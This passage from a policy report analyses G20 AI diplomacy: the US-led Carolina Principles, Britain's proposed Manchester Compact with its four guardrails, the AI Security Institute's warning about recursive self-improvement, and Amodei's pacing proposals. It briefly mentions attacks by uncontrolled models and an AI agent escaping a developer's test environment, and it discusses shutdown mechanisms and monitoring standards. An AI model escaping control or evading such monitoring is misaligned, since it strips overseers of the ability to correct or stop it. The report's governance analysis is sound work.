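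The European Commission also had reservations. InfoCom reported that Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, supported innovation but pointed to the recent attacks by uncontrolled models and called for close international coordination. Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also said international standards were needed. The Commission still endorsed the text, which goes to the leaders for formal adoption in Miami in December.

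### Did South Africa take part?

The two Chapel Hill documents don't show whether South Africa took part. Both are written on behalf of the "Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill", and neither lists the countries present. Donald Trump had announced in November 2025 that he would not invite South Africa to the Miami summit, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said all the G20 nations had endorsed the principles, and IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) reported a consensus.

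Reports that "all 20" members agreed don't show whether every member did, because the G20 has 21 members. One could have been missing, or reporters could have taken the number from the group's name. It is safe to say only that every delegation present agreed.

The comparison between the two presidencies depends partly on whether South Africa attended. If it was absent, the American chair reached consensus among a smaller group than Britain will probably face. South Africa might have asked for changes, since it is a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

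The G20 had already acted without a member in November 2025, when leaders in Johannesburg issued a declaration despite a US boycott of the summit. In practice, consensus has recently meant agreement among those who attend. Britain could in theory use that precedent if the United States stayed away from Manchester, but a text adopted without US agreement would not cover most frontier developers.

### The Manchester Compact

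Andy Burnham began to describe his plan at the UN on 22 September, when he presented Britain as an honest broker, according to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026). He recalled that the G20 had used small working groups during the financial crisis to agree on principles that each country then implemented. He wanted to do the same for AI, with common principles and standards on transparency and access, as reported in ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026).

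On 30 November he gave the plan its name and four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office set out:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

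Burnham wants leaders to agree the compact at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, the dates given in the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*.

#### The institute's letter and its standards

His immediate reason was *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by the institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). They were mainly concerned with recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a more capable successor, which then builds the next. According to The Straits Times, they wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months".

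The Russian business site Inc. Russia summarises their evidence. In August, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher now oversees AI agents that do almost six eight-hour days' worth of work every day, up from half a day's worth at the start of the year. Neither figure shows that AI can build its successor alone, and Anthropic has recorded no fully autonomous development. Much of the data consists of the companies' own estimates.

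The directors see a danger even in partial automation. If AI writes more code and runs more experiments than people can check, companies will have to leave the checking to other AI systems, and a mistake that these systems miss could affect the next generation of models. Developers also use their strongest models internally for months before release, so governments learn late what those models can do. But the directors also noted that shortages of computing power or data could slow progress.

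The institute plans to publish draft standards on monitoring advanced models, transparency about automated research, and risk management. Burnham's office called them "international standards" and promised details before the Miami summit, while Inc. Russia describes them as voluntary standards for the industry. The descriptions are compatible because governments can discuss standards that companies don't have to follow.

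#### Doubts about the plan

Politico reported that few people knew what form the compact would take, and this remains the most basic objection. Enikos, which relayed the report, used the phrase "coalition of the willing" in its headline. Unlike a G20 agreement, such a coalition could leave out reluctant states.

Access to models is another problem. The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* cites reports that Anthropic withheld its latest model from the AI Security Institute. If the institute can't rely on access at home, other governments will wonder whether it can deliver the help it offers them. In ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, Stuart Harvey, who runs the firm Datactic, argues that developers are unlikely to volunteer transparency and that Britain should consider making it a condition of operating there.

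### Amodei's two essays

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Developers in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, their governments would seek coordination with authoritarian states.

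Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China so that it does not overtake the United States during a slowdown. This makes his plan hard for Beijing to accept. China has voiced concern that American calls for a slowdown are a coordinated effort to stop it from catching up, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026).

He published a second part on 30 November, the day Burnham named the compact and two days after the two men had spoken. It concerns national legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, his proposals include:

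- mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally;
- independent tests, with a government power to block unsafe models;
- evaluators based inside the companies;
- safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing their models further;
- a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor.

The waiting period would matter more as development sped up. Suppose a developer takes four months to build each new model. A three-month wait would lengthen the cycle to seven months, a factor of 1.75. If AI cut the building time to one month, the same wait would quadruple the cycle to four months. But the rule covers what a company does with a model before anyone outside has seen it, so it could work only if evaluators were already inside the company.

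Amodei says that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Because the delay is a sacrifice for the company, it is better evidence of his sincerity than his essay. But he rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that humans can't control, and Casar says slowing down is not enough. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful management can make AI safe, and that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing to build AI itself.

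Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Trump opposes both pacing and binding rules on AI. After the midterm elections the Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 members of the House. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks a strong general law is unlikely to get that many votes, but he sees signs that mandatory incident reporting to Congress could. An American law on reporting would help Burnham more than a presidential endorsement of the compact, because it would bind the developers.

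### Can the two texts coexist?

G20 texts often coexist because a new one doesn't repeal earlier ones. In Chapel Hill, ministers acknowledged the 2019 AI Principles while promoting quite different priorities, and Britain could acknowledge the Carolina Principles in the same way.

The two texts are also compatible on several points of substance. Burnham said in September that each country would carry out common principles itself, which respects the national sovereignty that the Carolina Principles protect. The Carolina text also supports voluntary cooperation, the sharing of best practice and international standards. Existing sector rules seldom cover an AI agent that escapes from a developer's test, because the developer may not yet be selling to any sector. Britain could therefore present loss of control as one of the "novel considerations" that justify new rules.

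Independent assessment is harder to agree on. Both chairs can support better ways of measuring AI, but they may disagree about a test that can delay a profitable model. American officials could cite the clause on the cost of delayed adoption, and British officials could cite the one on adapting regulation to new evidence. Each clause is vague enough to support either side, so the leaders could approve both texts without deciding whether a model has to pass a test before release.

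A limit on development would conflict with the main purpose of the Carolina Principles, which is to speed up research and adoption. It might not contradict any single clause, since the aims are flexible. But a government would find it awkward to support a cap in Manchester after calling for faster development in Miami.

### How far the chair can move the group

Earlier chairs have changed the focus of the G20's work on AI. In September 2024, under Brazil's presidency, ministers linked AI to sustainable development and to reducing inequality, and reaffirmed the importance of safety and human rights (G20, 2024). Neither Chapel Hill document mentions human rights. The two groups of ministers had different responsibilities, but the change still shows that members will approve a text with the chair's emphasis if it requires little of them.

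A simple model shows why a chair has less influence over how much members must do. Suppose a text can have any strictness from 0, which is the same as no text, to 10. For illustration, say the United States prefers 1, China prefers 3 and Britain prefers 8. Each member accepts any text that is at least as close to its preference as what will happen otherwise.

If failed talks would leave no text, the United States will accept anything up to 2. An American chair would propose 1, and everyone would agree. A British chair would propose 2, the most it could get. Changing the chair therefore moves the text by 1, although the two chairs' preferences are 7 apart.

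| What changes | Strictest text the United States accepts | What Britain can get |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; failure means no text | 2 | 2 |
| A serious incident moves the American preference from 1 to 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Other members will adopt a text at 5 without the United States, and it will affect American developers anyway | 5 | 5 |

China accepts the result in all three cases. In the third, the British chair gains influence because it can credibly go ahead without Washington. But the example assumes that exclusion would hurt American companies as much as the rules would. If the others only signed a declaration, the United States could ignore it, and Britain would again get no more than 2. The American government could also retaliate, which could put at risk the new AI defence partnership that Britain announced with the United States in September.

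The model leaves out persuasion. A chair can commission evidence, hold meetings and help officials find a text they all prefer, and the institute's letter and draft standards serve that purpose. If the letter and standards change what American officials think is in their interest, Britain will achieve far more than it could by controlling the agenda.

### Matching each clause to an instrument and a venue

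The following table gives the weakest instrument that would plausibly change what frontier developers do, for each of the compact's four guardrails and for a limit on development. This division is this report's analysis, and no government has proposed it.

| Clause | Weakest effective instrument | Venue able to adopt it | States it needs | Likeliest point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | A technical standard that national law makes compulsory | Safety institutes to draft it, the G20 to endorse it and national legislatures to enforce it | The United States and China | Nobody can yet test reliably whether people can control a highly capable model |
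| Transparency and incident reporting | A nonbinding text with a definition, a deadline and named recipients, plus national reporting laws | The G20, ideally with a definition that the United States and China have already agreed | The United States, and China for incidents at Chinese developers | A developer notices too late, or a government keeps the incident secret |
| Independent assessment | An informal agreement on test methods, plus a legal right of access to models | The network of AI safety institutes, with a separate arrangement for China | The United States, China for its own models, and a state with skilled testers, such as Britain | A developer or its government withholds the model |
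| Public benefit | A communiqué that names donors and sums | The G20 or the UN | Several rich donors, though no particular one | Nobody pays |
| Limit on development | A binding agreement with verification | The United States and China together, then the G20 or the UN Security Council to extend it | The United States and China | Each suspects that the other will cheat, or one refuses to negotiate |

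#### Human control

A declaration would be too weak here because a developer under competitive pressure could interpret "control" to suit itself. A standard could instead require things an auditor can check, such as a working shutdown mechanism and alarms that sound when an agent leaves its test environment. It would have to apply during training and internal use as well as after release. Passing the audit would show that the controls existed, but not that they would work against a much more capable system.

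#### Transparency and incident reporting

This guardrail needs little legal force between states, but a legal duty matters within each country because the developer may want to stay silent. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services and data centres, would require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours, and an AI rule could use the same deadline.

The reporting period also has to start at the right moment. OpenAI noticed the Hugging Face attack six days after it ended, so a report due within 24 hours of detection could have come a week after the attack. A reporting rule therefore depends on the monitoring that the human-control standard would require.

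#### Independent assessment

Voluntary access is formally the weakest instrument, and reports about Anthropic's latest model suggest that it fails when a developer has a reason to refuse. A national law could give evaluators a right to test. Amodei's proposed embedded evaluators would go further, because they could watch training as well as test the finished model. Governments would still need the institutes to agree on methods, or a company might face ten different tests and look for the easiest.

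China could run the same tests through its own institutions without joining the existing network. Other governments would then have to decide whether to trust the results. They might start by having China and the network test the same openly available model, which would expose differences in method without revealing trade secrets.

#### Public benefit

Political promises are enough for this guardrail because no state gains by secretly breaking them. The guardrail is also the closest to what ministers endorsed in Chapel Hill, where they supported AI in healthcare and education. Its main value to Britain may be that it gives poorer members a reason to accept the reporting and testing clauses. However, a communiqué alone can't deliver the part about bad actors, which needs security standards and tests.

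#### A limit on development

A softer instrument would let each side abandon the limit once its rival had slowed down. The agreement would need the president's support, but it need not go to the Senate as a treaty. In 1972 Congress approved the first US–Soviet limits on long-range missiles by a joint resolution, which needs only a majority in each chamber to pass, though today it would usually need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster.

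Amodei's waiting period would be a milder limit but hard to verify from abroad. Inspectors might count chips or measure a data centre's electricity use, but neither would show whether a company was using its newest model to design the next one. Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend faster work on technology to verify agreements between parties that distrust each other in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They don't yet know whether slowing AI is worth the drawbacks, but think governments won't have the option unless they prepare for it.

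Burnham left a limit out of the compact. Adding one before the United States and China had agreed on it would give either of them a strong reason to veto the whole text, including the clause on incident reporting that both might otherwise accept.
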